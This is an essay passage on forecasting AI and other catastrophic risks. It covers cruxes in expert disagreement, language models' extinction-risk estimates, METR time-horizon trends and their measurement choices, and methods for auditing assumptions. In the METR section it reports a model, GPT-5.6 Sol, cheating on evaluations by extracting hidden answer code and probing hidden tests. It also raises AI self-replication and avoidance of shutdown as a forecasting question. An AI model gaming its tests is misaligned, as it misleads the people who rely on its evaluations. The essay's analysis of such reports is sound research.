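An informative question may not, on average, bring two people's estimates closer together. Suppose both lines above concern the same question, and both people think a no is four times as likely as a yes. A yes would leave their estimates less than 3 points apart, while a no would leave them more than 29 points apart. Weighted by those chances, the average gap is 24 points, exactly what it was before. This follows from the rules of probability, since a person's present estimate is already the average of the estimates she expects to hold after the answer. The two can expect to converge only if they disagree about how likely a yes is, or if the answer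 could make the sceptic more worried than the concerned participant.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find before 2030 that a system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said a demonstration would change their views. The concerned participants said they would worry less if years of progress produced no such system. For the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, learning the answer should narrow the gap between their estimates by 5%, from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points.

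Most other cruxes mattered to only one side. The concerned group wanted to know how research on controlling AI would turn out, while the sceptics wanted to know about lethal technologies and whether AI systems would be found seeking power in harmful ways. Near-term economic effects, though often debated in public, mattered little to either group. One of the most informative questions for each group was whether its own members would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because people expect trusted colleagues to change their minds only in response to important new information, though some people may simply follow their friends' views.

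The organisers chose these 22 people because they disagreed, so the gap between them can't show how divided experts are in general. The 5% covers only questions that these participants thought of and that could be settled by 2030, so other evidence could still reduce the rest of the disagreement. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues have since interviewed 24 other experts and forecasters to find better questions (*Conditional Trees*, 2024).

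### The next thousand years

The two groups agreed on more than their headline figures suggest. The sceptics gave a median 90% chance, and the concerned 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. Their forecasts were also close for a wider set of harms over the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned 40%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or push human well-being below 4 on a scale of 10 in that time.

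The sceptics' 30% is 250 times their 0.12% estimate for existential catastrophe by 2100. The longer period accounts for part of the difference. A constant yearly risk that adds up to 30% over a thousand years gives about 2.7% by 2100, which is still more than 20 times 0.12%. The rest of the difference must come from the wider set of harms, or from the sceptics expecting most of the danger in later centuries.

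The two groups disagreed partly about timing. Asked by what year they expected AI to displace humans as the main force that determines the future, the concerned group gave a median of 2045 and the sceptics 2450. The sceptics doubted that superiority in mental work would soon give AI comparable physical power. They also thought that AI systems would less often develop goals that might lead to extinction, that killing every human would remain difficult even for an advanced system, and that society would respond better to the danger.

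These beliefs came from different starting points. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned started from the fact that humans wiped out many large mammals on most continents, and expected a more intelligent species to do the same to humans. The concerned were also more willing to trust an argument with many steps. A careful defence of each premise in Carlsmith's argument will do little to persuade a forecaster who distrusts such arguments in general.

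They may disagree less about policy than about probabilities. Several sceptics called their own estimates worryingly high, and one saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of losing 60% of humanity.

### Language models and the figure of 10%

In November 2026 the psychologist Julian Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers the first of the researchers' extinction questions, word for word. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk 2026) reports the results. Each model had to give a probability between 0 and 1, a range it was 90% confident contained the answer, the most likely of four causes, and a short explanation. Kauk ran every query five times at each level of reasoning a model offered and averaged the five answers.

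| | Language models | AI researchers, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 241 | 1,321 |
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation | 4.6 points | 23.0 points |

Averaging each model's answers across runs makes the models look a little more alike compared with the researchers, who each answered only once. Kauk's figures for the variation between runs imply that single answers from the models would have a standard deviation of around 6 points, still far below the researchers' 23.

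Newer models gave estimates that were closer together than those of older models, but not higher. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. A typical model gave about 7% at the lowest prices and 13% at the highest. Longer reasoning hardly changed the estimate but raised the top of the range around it. In 88% of answers, the models named loss of control over AI as the most likely cause.

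If 241 people had reached similar estimates independently, the agreement would be impressive. Averaging cancels errors only to the extent that they differ, however. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ, then n models are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, the 241 models are worth about ten. With 0.5, they are worth two. Their narrow spread gives no help in finding ρ, because an error that all the models share moves every answer in the same direction and leaves them just as close together.

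The correlation is probably high, because developers train their models on much of the same text, which may include the 2023 survey and reports of its results, and use similar methods to shape how models answer. Kauk found that 18% of the explanations mentioned surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters, and concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements. Newer models agree with each other more, but this may only be because their training has become more alike.

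Simple copying would not obviously produce the link with price. More capable models' estimates might partly reflect information about their own abilities. These models might also have absorbed more of the writing by people who worry about AI, or have learned to give the answer that a well-read person would. Kauk suggests testing whether the estimates correlate with measured abilities, and whether they persist when developers leave published estimates out of the training data. He used a single English prompt, and nobody yet knows whether the models' answers would still converge on 10% if the prompt required the form "1 in X".

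For now, the study is better evidence about what people will hear from AI systems than about the risk itself. Someone who asks several chatbots will probably get an answer near 10% from most of them and may think the question is settled, although the researchers who answered the same question gave answers ranging from 0% to 100%.

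## AI timelines and the choice of trend

A forecaster who gives the risk of AI catastrophe by 2100 has also assumed something about when dangerous AI systems will arrive. If a catastrophe requires such a system, then for any date T

P(catastrophe by T) = P(arrival by T) × P(catastrophe by T | arrival by T).

The first factor is Carlsmith's first premise, a 65% chance that people can build such systems by 2070. The arrival date can also affect the second factor. Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk is 20% if these systems arrive before 2030, because nobody will be ready, and 5% if they arrive later. With a 30% chance of early arrival, her overall risk is 9.5%. If she doubles that chance to 60%, the overall risk rises to 14%, although she has learned nothing about how AI systems behave. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains why speed might matter. If AI helps to build its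 successors, each new model arrives sooner and leaves less time to check that the last one was safe.

Many forecasters work out arrival dates from a trend that the AI-testing organisation METR measures.

### Measuring AI in human hours

METR gives AI systems about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a skilled person a second and the longest more than 20 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a system's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human time, at which it is expected to succeed half the time. The horizon measures difficulty, not how long the system can work alone. AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

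Each system tries each task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting the probability to 80% gives the 80% horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β). For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, h is about 12 hours and β about 0.6, so the 80% horizon is only about 70 minutes.

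How long the tasks take people is uncertain too. METR's testers have about five years of relevant experience but come to each task as a new employee would, and someone who already knew the project would often be faster. As of January 2026, METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* calls the tasks contrived and the sample of testers small and biased.

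### Three doubling times

Horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so forecasters summarise the trend by its doubling time. In January, METR (2026) published three doubling times, which differ in how far back the record goes. The table uses each to estimate when a 12-hour horizon would reach one working month. A working month is about 167 hours (a twelfth of a 2,000-hour year), which is 3.8 doublings from 12 hours. Each estimate starts from 20 February 2026, when METR added Opus 4.6 to its tracker.

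| Models included | Doubling time | Time to a one-month horizon | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 197 days | 746 days | March 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 497 days | July 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 336 days | January 2027 |

The choice of starting year moves the date by 14 months. Using a long record reduces the risk of mistaking a run of good models for a trend, but a short one is a better guide if the pace of progress changed around 2024. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress had accelerated on three measures, but these are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can therefore train AI by trial and error. The fast trend may not apply to work that is harder to check.

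The trend also depends on which tasks are used to measure it. METR had just enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, which lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. The estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The January 2027 date would move to April 2027 if the old doubling time were used.

Even with a perfect set of tasks, doublings of the time horizon might not all be equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though each is a tenfold increase. GPT-4o, from 2024, had a horizon of around six minutes, so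 the trend since 2024 starts within this easier range, which probably explains some of its speed.

### What happens when METR changes its model

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it calculated time horizons. Its software had been penalizing steep curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow. For the strongest systems, a shallower curve crosses 50% success at a longer task length, so the correction cut recent horizons by up to 20%. Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to 12, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

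Later that month, METR (2026) published a study of how other reasonable choices would change the estimates. The table gives some of the results for Opus 4.6. The last column shows how far each change would shift the date when the horizon reaches one month, assuming the horizon doubles every 131 days.

| Calculation | 50% horizon | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected model | 11 h 59 min | |
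| Before the correction | about 14.5 h | 36 days earlier |
| Counting every task under 15 minutes as a success | about 9 h | 54 days later |
| Adjusting for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min | 85 days later |
| Using only tasks METR has kept private | 7 h 11 min | 97 days later |
| Private tasks, adjusted for errors in the human times | 5 h 20 min | 153 days later |

In the third row, better results on short tasks counterintuitively reduce the 50% horizon by a quarter. AI systems occasionally fail very easy tasks, and the logistic curve treats such failures as almost impossible. Fitting them makes the curve shallower, which extends it at the long end, where METR has no tasks over 30 hours to constrain it. Without the failures the curve is steeper, so the 50% horizon falls while the 80% horizon almost doubles.

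*How to game the METR plot* describes a similar problem with an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model succeeded on about 60% of tasks that take people one to two hours, yet METR gave it a horizon of 59 minutes. Its failure on every task in the two-to-four-hour range lowered the whole curve.

The adjustment for human times is the least certain in the table. METR thinks 80% of its estimated task lengths are within a factor of four of the true length. Because the estimates are noisy, the longest ones are more likely than not to be too high, which inflates the horizons of systems that can do those tasks. METR could not rule out any correction to those horizons from zero to a 60% reduction.

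Most of these alternatives fall within METR's published margin of error, which for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. At 89 days per doubling, the low end of that range would reach one month in May 2027 and the high end in June 2026. METR considers task selection a bigger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve. Applying the same changes to every system could also alter the doubling time, so the last column does not capture their full effect.

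### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same basic set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others it put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
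|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none given |

If the time horizon doubles every 89 days, it reaches one month in June 2027 based on the first figure and in October 2026 based on the second. On the third figure, GPT-5.6 Sol had already passed one month. METR's usual rule makes sense for someone who wants to know how much honest work the system will do. The rule may understate ability, because a system that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it properly. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating avoids that problem but leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most.

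METR did not regard any of the three as a robust measurement. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading systems, partly from other test scores and partly from the long-term trend in AI abilities. Checking a doubtful result against the trend is sensible, but the result can't then be used as independent evidence for the trend. Measurements of other strong systems have the same limits. In May METR had added a warning to its tracker that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

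### Measurements from inside the companies

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's next round of measurements. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new collection includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but the systems did worse on tasks that called for judgement. When METR asked the systems to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful.

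AI companies have begun to publish results from their own research, where tasks are messier than METR's. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October the success rate of the company's coding agents rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

METR's curve, drawn through each month's pair of results with each rate placed at the middle of its range, gives a rough horizon for real work. At 50% success, the horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months. At 80% success, it rises only from 13 minutes to 16. Most of these values lie outside the two ranges, so they are not precise, but the same data can suggest rapid growth or almost none, depending on how reliable the AI has to be.

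In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates that the horizon on real work, at the 80% success level, is 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous or impossible tasks, and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's data are 33 and 41 times higher. He concludes that forecasters have been misled about both the level and the growth of AI abilities. He seems right about the level, although METR itself warns that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs. But growth matters more than level for a forecast. If horizons on real work doubled every 89 days, even a hundredfold gap would close in about 19 months. Naam's case therefore depends mainly on his finding that, from June to October, the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew far more slowly than forecast, and that finding covers only four months.

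Extrapolation has also underestimated how fast AI would improve. *Think Fast*, a study that used data up to April 2026, measured time horizons on tasks that AI systems solve without writing out their reasoning. Its median forecast was that these horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028, and it projected 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the horizon of OpenAI's newest flagship model at probably 15 to 40 minutes already.

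AI may now be changing the trend itself. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. It found that since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved on the company's internal index of test scores at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed most of the acceleration by October 2026 to help from AI. But according to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

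The cause matters because AI assistance could speed up its own improvement, whereas spending must eventually stop growing so fast. Outsiders can't settle the question. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so anyone who adopts METR's conclusion has to take the reasoning behind it partly on trust.

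### AI 2027 and the shape of the curve

The best-known forecast built on METR's trend is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and others at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It came with two models of when AI would match the best human programmers. One extended the trend until the time horizon was long enough for this. The other estimated when AI would master a set of research-engineering tests, then added time for each remaining gap between the tests and real work.

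Both allowed for growth faster than exponential, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. One argument for this is that later doublings should be easier, because a programmer who can manage a six-month project already has most of the skills needed for a year-long one. Another is that an exponential curve never reaches a point at which AI can do tasks of any length, though people seem to manage very long projects.

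Suppose that the next doubling takes D days and each one after it takes 10% less time. The time needed for n doublings is

D + 0.9D + 0.81D + … = 10D × (1 − 0.9ⁿ).

As n grows, this approaches 10D, so the horizon becomes infinite after ten times the current doubling time. For a given D, that date is the same whatever the current horizon, whether 12 seconds or 12 hours.

In 2025 the blogger titotal criticised the models for using a faster-than-exponential curve with too little justification and for fitting the historical data poorly. A comparison by METR gives some support to the criticism about fit. For systems released up to March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbolic curve, which, like the models' curve, becomes infinite at a finite date. The forecasters replied to titotal that their case for faster-than-exponential growth was mainly conceptual, and they later published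 a revised model.

Newer data are less decisive about which trend to use. METR put GPT-4's time horizon at 3.5 minutes in March 2023, and Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026. Those two points fit a steady doubling every 140 days, but they also fit a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, if the next doubling after February 2026 takes 86 days.

| Horizon | Steady doubling | Doublings that shrink by 10% |
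|---|---|---|
| One working month | August 2027 | End of November 2026 |
| One working year | December 2028 | End of May 2027 |
| Three working years | July 2029 | End of July 2027 |
| Infinite | Never | End of June 2028 |

The shorter doubling times METR reports for more recent periods fit the second curve, but also fit a single increase in speed around 2024 followed by steady growth. The two explanations give similar values for the past but very different dates for reaching a three-year horizon.

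Early tests of the *AI 2027* curve were also ambiguous. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reported in August that GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. A reader pointed out that the faster-than-exponential curve reached four hours by the end of the year, and took the gap as strong evidence against the curve. Naam puts Claude Mythos Preview at four hours in early 2026. If that is right, the curve was months too early, though Mythos was at the edge of what METR's tasks could measure.

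### What counts as arrival

After choosing a curve, a forecaster still has to decide how long a horizon is enough. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project brought its dates forward partly by lowering the horizon it required. A cut from three working years to one removes log₂ 3, or about 1.6, doublings. This brings arrival forward by seven months on the steady curve in the table and by two months on the shrinking one. Lowering the requirement may be justified if AI has proved useful on large projects sooner than expected. But a reader who sees only the new date could easily mistake the whole change for faster progress.

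The project moved its dates again after METR's report on Anthropic. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Kokotajlo as expecting an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, "in 2027 after all". In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi agrees that the date should move closer but puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He adds that people who compare timelines often mean different milestones.

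The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts in the spring of 2026, and their median date for artificial general intelligence was 2050. The median among superforecasters was 2047. The institute's definition requires AI to do better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. An AI that could automate all AI research but was a mediocre lawyer would not qualify.

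The 2050 date also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree by then that it had. If the two medians belonged to one person, her chance of AGI by 2050 would be

0.8 × 50% = 40%,

and her unconditional median would fall after 2050. The date may still be too late, since forecasters in the institute's 2022 tournament underestimated AI progress. The survey also came before METR's report on Anthropic.

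An estimate of the danger from self-improving AI needs a date for the automation of AI research, which could come well before AI outperforms the best professionals in every office job. Using the 2050 date for outperforming professionals would implicitly assume that both happen at the same time.

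## Methods for finding, testing and reporting assumptions

A forecaster who uses the 2050 date for AGI to judge the danger from self-improving AI assumes that AI will not automate research before it masters office work. Once somebody writes this assumption down, readers can reject it and use another date. Intelligence analysts, military planners and engineers have developed routines for writing down such assumptions, then grading and testing them.

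### Searching for unstated premises

The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer*, a manual for intelligence analysts, explains that they need such routines because their information is incomplete and ambiguous and the human mind has limits. In one widely used routine, the key assumptions check, the analyst writes down her conclusion and lists every claim that must be true for it to hold, including those so familiar that nobody mentions them. She then asks why she believes each one and what could make it false. If the analyst in the invented estimate of nuclear war had done this, she would probably have noticed that a false alarm could start a war without a crisis.

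Drawing the route to a disaster can reveal missing steps. Convergence Analysis' *Causal diagrams of the paths to existential catastrophe* starts from the claim that bioengineering could lead to extinction and fills in the steps in between. Somebody develops dangerous knowledge, it spreads, somebody uses it, people die, civilisation collapses, and the survivors never recover. The diagrams also include routes that skip some of these steps. The developers might use the knowledge themselves without it spreading, or a pathogen might escape from the laboratory without anyone using it deliberately. Suppose the knowledge has a 20% chance of spreading and, if it spreads, a 5% chance of being used to cause harm. That route has a 1% chance of causing harm. A separate 1% chance of a laboratory accident would roughly double the total, and stricter publication rules wouldn't reduce the chance of an accident.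 Convergence Analysis did not design the diagrams for slow catastrophes such as global warming, or for risks that affect one another.

James Dewar and his colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed assumption-based planning for the US Army. Planners look for assumptions that are load-bearing, meaning the plan would have to change if they failed, and vulnerable, meaning they might fail during the plan's lifetime. For each one, planners choose signposts that would warn them of failure, actions that help keep the assumption true, and hedges in case it fails anyway. For example, a government that funds influenza research may assume that laboratories report every infection. A blood test that reveals an unreported infection would be a signpost, legal protection for staff who report accidents would help keep the assumption true, and a stock of antiviral drugs would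 be a hedge.

A red team is a group assigned to attack other people's plans or arguments. Ord and colleagues, for example, suggest having a second team try to prove that a collider is dangerous. The attackers need different assumptions from the defenders, because they may overlook any that both teams share.

Researchers can also look for assumptions while collecting expert opinion. In the Delphi technique, developed at RAND, experts give their estimates anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and revise. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) adds a discussion between two rounds of private estimates. Experts first give the lowest and highest values they consider plausible, then a best guess. During the discussion, they often discover that they have interpreted the question differently, which averaging their answers would conceal.

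Beard and colleagues want researchers on existential risk to use such methods more. They also describe Roger Cooke's approach, which gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions with known answers. In several studies this weighting predicted better than a simple average, but no test question can show who is good at predicting human extinction. Structured discussion doesn't guarantee agreement. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the superforecasters and the specialists disagreed about as much after months of argument as before, although later researchers could examine the reasons participants had written down.

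### Grading assumptions by their origins

An estimate may depend on dozens of assumptions, and readers need to know which are weakest. In 1990 Silvio Funtowicz and Jerry Ravetz proposed that numbers used in policy should carry five labels, known as NUSAP: numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. Spread is the margin of error, assessment is a judgement of how reliable the number is, and pedigree describes how somebody arrived at it. *What do I make of your Latinorum?* (Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues, 2012) describes several five-point scales that assessors use to score pedigree. The scale for evidence runs from a large sample of direct measurements down to crude speculation, and another records whether anyone has compared the number with independent measurements. The hundredfold reduction in risk that Fouchier credited to quarantine would score near the bottom of both, because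 nobody had measured the effect.

The method's best-known test on a catastrophe concerned the cost of a nuclear accident. In the 1990s a European research project called ExternE tried to price the harm that electricity generation does to third parties. *Quantification of health and environmental impacts of a nuclear accident* (Schneider, 2013) lists some of the inputs to its cost estimate for a severe accident. The reactor was a French 1,300-megawatt model. The estimate of how much radioactivity would be released came from an international comparison of studies, and the chance of a core melt came from a French probabilistic safety analysis, the kind of study that WASH-1400 had pioneered.

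A hypothetical example shows how much depends on that last number. If a core melt costs €100 billion and happens once in 20,000 reactor-years, the expected cost is €5 million per reactor per year. A 1,300-megawatt reactor that runs 80% of the time produces about 9.1 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so accidents add 0.055 cents to the cost of each kilowatt-hour. At the worldwide rate of five melts in 14,500 reactor-years, they add 0.38 cents, about seven times as much. The calculation also assumes that a one in 20,000 chance of losing €100 billion is no worse than a certain loss of €5 million, which is a value judgement.

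Laes, Meskens and van der Sluijs (2011), in *On the contribution of external cost calculations to energy system governance*, identified 30 steps and assumptions in ExternE's calculation. Stakeholders chose the six most contentious in an internet survey, and a workshop of stakeholders and experts then graded those six for pedigree. The workshop participants generally found the assumptions not very plausible and open to disagreement. They also thought that the ExternE researchers' working circumstances had strongly influenced their choices. Laes and colleagues concluded that the calculated cost had limited validity as an indicator of whether nuclear power is sustainable.

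Saltelli and colleagues put the outcome more strongly, saying that stakeholders substantially rejected the model. Jeroen van der Sluijs helped to write both papers, so this is not an independent opinion. The panel graded only the six assumptions that people already disliked most, which made low marks likely. Low marks also don't show whether the true cost is higher or lower than ExternE's figure. But the most contentious assumptions are the right ones to check first if the estimate depends on them, and a government that wanted to use the figure would have had to defend them.

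Kloprogge, Van der Sluijs and Petersen (2011), in *A method for the analysis of assumptions in model-based environmental assessments*, assess assumptions by both their pedigree and their influence on the result. Poorly supported assumptions need attention first if they have a large effect on the result, and can wait if they hardly affect it.

The Dutch national public health institute calculated that overhead power lines might cause 0.4 to 0.5 extra cases of childhood leukaemia a year, out of about 110 in the country. A later team identified 35 assumptions behind this estimate, some of them missing from the institute's report, and ranked them at a workshop that included the institute's own experts. The assumptions that affected the result most also had the worst pedigrees. The top-ranked assumption was that power lines cause leukaemia at all. The ministry had asked the institute to assume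 this, so anyone who quotes the result without that condition presents an assumption as a finding. The workshop participants thought the most troublesome assumptions were in numbers that the institute had borrowed from epidemiologists before it began calculating. ExternE had also borrowed its core-melt probability.

### Changing inputs one at a time and together

Many analysts test a model by changing one input while holding the others fixed, but they can miss a danger that arises only when two assumptions fail together. Suppose a laboratory relies on a vaccine and on quarantine, and an analyst thinks that each has an independent 10% chance of being useless. If both are useless, the yearly risk of an outbreak is one in 1,000. If either works, the risk is practically zero. When she starts from the case in which both work and switches off only the vaccine or only quarantine, the risk stays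 near zero, so she might conclude that neither assumption matters.

Variance-based sensitivity analysis changes all the inputs together and then works out how much each contributes to the spread of the results. The first-order index of an input X is

S = Var(E[Y|X]) / Var(Y),

where Y is the model's output, E is the mean and Var is the variance, a measure of spread. The analyst fixes X at one value, averages the output over everything else, and sees how much that average changes when she moves X.

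In units of one in 1,000, the outbreak risk is 1 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 0.01 − 0.01² = 0.0099. The expected risk is 0.1 if the vaccine is useless and 0 if it works, and the variance of those two values is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.0009. The vaccine and quarantine therefore each have an index of 0.0009/0.0099, or 9%. The remaining 82% comes from the interaction between them. The more reliable each measure is, the larger the share of the uncertainty that comes from both failing together.

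Varying one input at a time misses a larger share of the possible combinations as the number of inputs grows. If a model has ten inputs and each can vary from −1 to 1, the possible combinations fill a ten-dimensional cube. An analyst who moves one input at a time from the centre stays inside a ball that fills 0.25% of the cube. Saltelli and colleagues cite a review which found that published sensitivity analyses, even in leading journals, usually used this method.

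Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate of expected deaths per laboratory-year is a product, so taking logarithms turns it into a sum with no interactions. If every value in their ranges is equally likely on a logarithmic scale, 72% of the variance in that sum comes from the death rate, which they put between 1% and 60%. The chance of global spread accounts for 27%, and the share of the world infected for 1%. The rate of laboratory infections accounts for none of it, because they used a single figure of 0.2%.

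But their two accident records give rates per worker that differ by a factor of about 165. If the infection rate could lie anywhere in a range that wide, it would account for 53% of the variance and become the most important input, while the death rate's share would fall to 34%. An input that the analyst doesn't vary always gets an index of zero, no matter how doubtful it is.

Varying an input won't expose a mistaken assumption if the true value lies outside the range tested. Saltelli and colleagues give an example from Yucca Mountain, in Nevada, where the US government planned to bury radioactive waste. The safety model had 286 sub-models and assumed that water seeped through the rock at 0.02 to 1 millimetre a year. Investigators then found a form of chlorine from atmospheric nuclear tests at the depth of the planned repository, which suggested a rate of about three metres a year, 3,000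 times the top of the range. The modellers had treated the rock as uniform, but water can run quickly through cracks.

### Auditing the model and its use

For this reason, Saltelli and colleagues propose sensitivity auditing, which examines a model's purpose as well as its inputs. Under its seven rules, an auditor checks whether anyone is using the mathematics to impress or confuse, searches for assumptions, and looks for uncertainty that the modellers have played down. She also finds the sensitive assumptions before critics do, makes the work open enough for others to repeat, and asks whether the model answers the right question. Finally, she tests the full range of assumptions together and focuses on the one result that matters for the decision.

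One of their cases is the formula that banks used before the 2008 financial crisis to price bundles of as many as 2,000 mortgages. It required an estimate of how likely two borrowers were to default together, which analysts took from a short period of rising house prices. Few borrowers defaulted together in those years, so the bundles looked safe. When prices fell, many defaulted for the same reason. An auditor could have asked which years the data came from without understanding the formula.

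The auditor should also bring in outsiders, including people the decision affects. Saltelli and colleagues suggest giving them information in layers, with more technical detail for those who want it.

The Norwegian risk researcher Terje Aven recommends a more specific test, which he calls assumption deviation risk. For each assumption, the analyst asks how reality might depart from it, how likely that is, what it would do to the result, and how good the evidence is for those answers. Fouchier's quarantine factor assumes that an exposed worker always stays at home. If one worker in ten goes out anyway, and quarantine does nothing in that case, the average reduction is

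(0.9 × 0.01) + (0.1 × 1) = 0.109,

so quarantine cuts the risk about ninefold instead of a hundredfold. If one worker in 100 goes out, it cuts the risk about fiftyfold. The evidence for choosing between these figures is weak, and Aven would want the analyst to report that along with the probabilities.

### A register for one estimate

An analyst can record the results of these checks in a register, with one row for each assumption. This register covers Lipsitch and Inglesby's original estimate.

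| Claim | Whether stated | Support | Effect on the answer | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories that alter influenza viruses have accidents as often as the average laboratory in the record | Yes, with a warning that most take extra precautions | Four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, none from a virus | A tenth of the accidents would mean a tenth of the risk | A long record from those laboratories alone |
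| Laboratory-years at all safety levels can stand in for those at level 3 | Yes | Nobody had published separate totals | If a quarter were at level 3, the risk would be four times higher | A count for each level |
| Laboratories report every infection | Implied by using the record; their later reply doubts it | Weak | If half go unreported, the risk doubles | Regular blood tests of staff |
| An infected worker has a 5% to 60% chance of starting a global outbreak | Yes, as a range | Several models | Twelvefold | Data on how often workers notice an exposure and stay isolated |
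| A virus that spreads between ferrets also spreads between people | Yes, as a possible objection | Animal experiments | If a quarter of such viruses do, the risk falls fourfold | Natural strains with the same changes that fail to spread between people |
| Between 1% and 60% of infected people die | Yes, as a range | Recorded H5N1 cases for the upper end | Sixtyfold | Blood surveys that find many unrecorded mild cases |
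| A virus can infect 38% of the world and kill 60% of those infected | Implied by multiplying the highest values | No influenza pandemic on record has done both | If so widespread a virus could kill at most 10%, the highest toll would fall from 1.6 billion to about 270 million | Evidence that very deadly strains spread poorly |
| Infections are accidental | Implied by using accident records | The records cannot show how often people would release a virus on purpose | Deliberate release would raise the risk; Millett and Snyder-Beattie guessed that misuse doubles it | A confirmed theft or deliberate release |

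The last column also shows which disputes more data could settle. Researchers would need about 15,000 laboratory-years without an infection to establish with 95% confidence that a laboratory's infection rate is below 0.02% a year, a tenth of Lipsitch and Inglesby's figure. Six laboratories would take 2,500 years to accumulate that many. Researchers could instead measure how often staff make particular mistakes, as Casagrande's team has begun to do. Counting the laboratory-years at each safety level would take far less time and might change the estimate by a factor of four.

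Other people might divide the estimate into different rows or disagree about what supports each one. They can do this more easily with a one-page table than with Gryphon's 1,021 pages. But a table this short leaves out most of the evidence, so a reader who doubts an entry still needs to check the sources.

### Evidence that the methods help

Much of the evidence for these methods comes from people who used them and liked the result. Boone, Van der Stede and colleagues (2010), in *NUSAP*, graded the assumptions in a model of *Salmonella* in minced pork. They reported that the scores helped them find the model's strong and weak points and redesign critical parts of it. This is encouraging, but no second team tried to improve the same model without the scores, so it is hard to say how much NUSAP contributed.

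Controlled comparisons are rarer, and their results are less favourable. David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami (2018) tested a related intelligence technique, the analysis of competing hypotheses, in which analysts compare each piece of evidence with every possible explanation. Analysts trained in the technique who used it were slightly less accurate than colleagues who had done neither. Adjusting the analysts' probabilities so that they added up correctly, and then averaging them, cut the error by more than half. The study did not test the key assumptions check, and a technique that fails to improve accuracy may still make an argument easier to dispute. Still, the results suggest that agencies shouldn't assume a structured procedure improves judgement merely because it looks careful.

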